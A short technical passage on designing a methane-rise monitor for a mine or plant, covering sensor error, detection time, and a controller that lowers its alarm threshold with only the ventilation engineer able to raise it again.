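The monitor itself needs a specification, because sensor errors can look like a fast rise in methane. If each reading can be wrong by 0.1 points in either direction, the difference between two readings can be wrong by 0.2. Reliably telling a rise of 0.03 points per second from one of 0.02 would then take more than 40 seconds, during which the methane would rise by 1.2 points. But any constant part of the error cancels out when one reading is subtracted from another, so if only 0.01 points of the error varies between readings, 5 seconds is enough.

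Even a fast monitor can be too late if the gas rises slowly to 1% and then rises faster. The monitor therefore protects more dependably against the next leak than against the current one. The controller can switch to a lower, previously approved threshold as soon as it detects a fast rise, but only the ventilation engineer should be able to authorise raising the threshold again.
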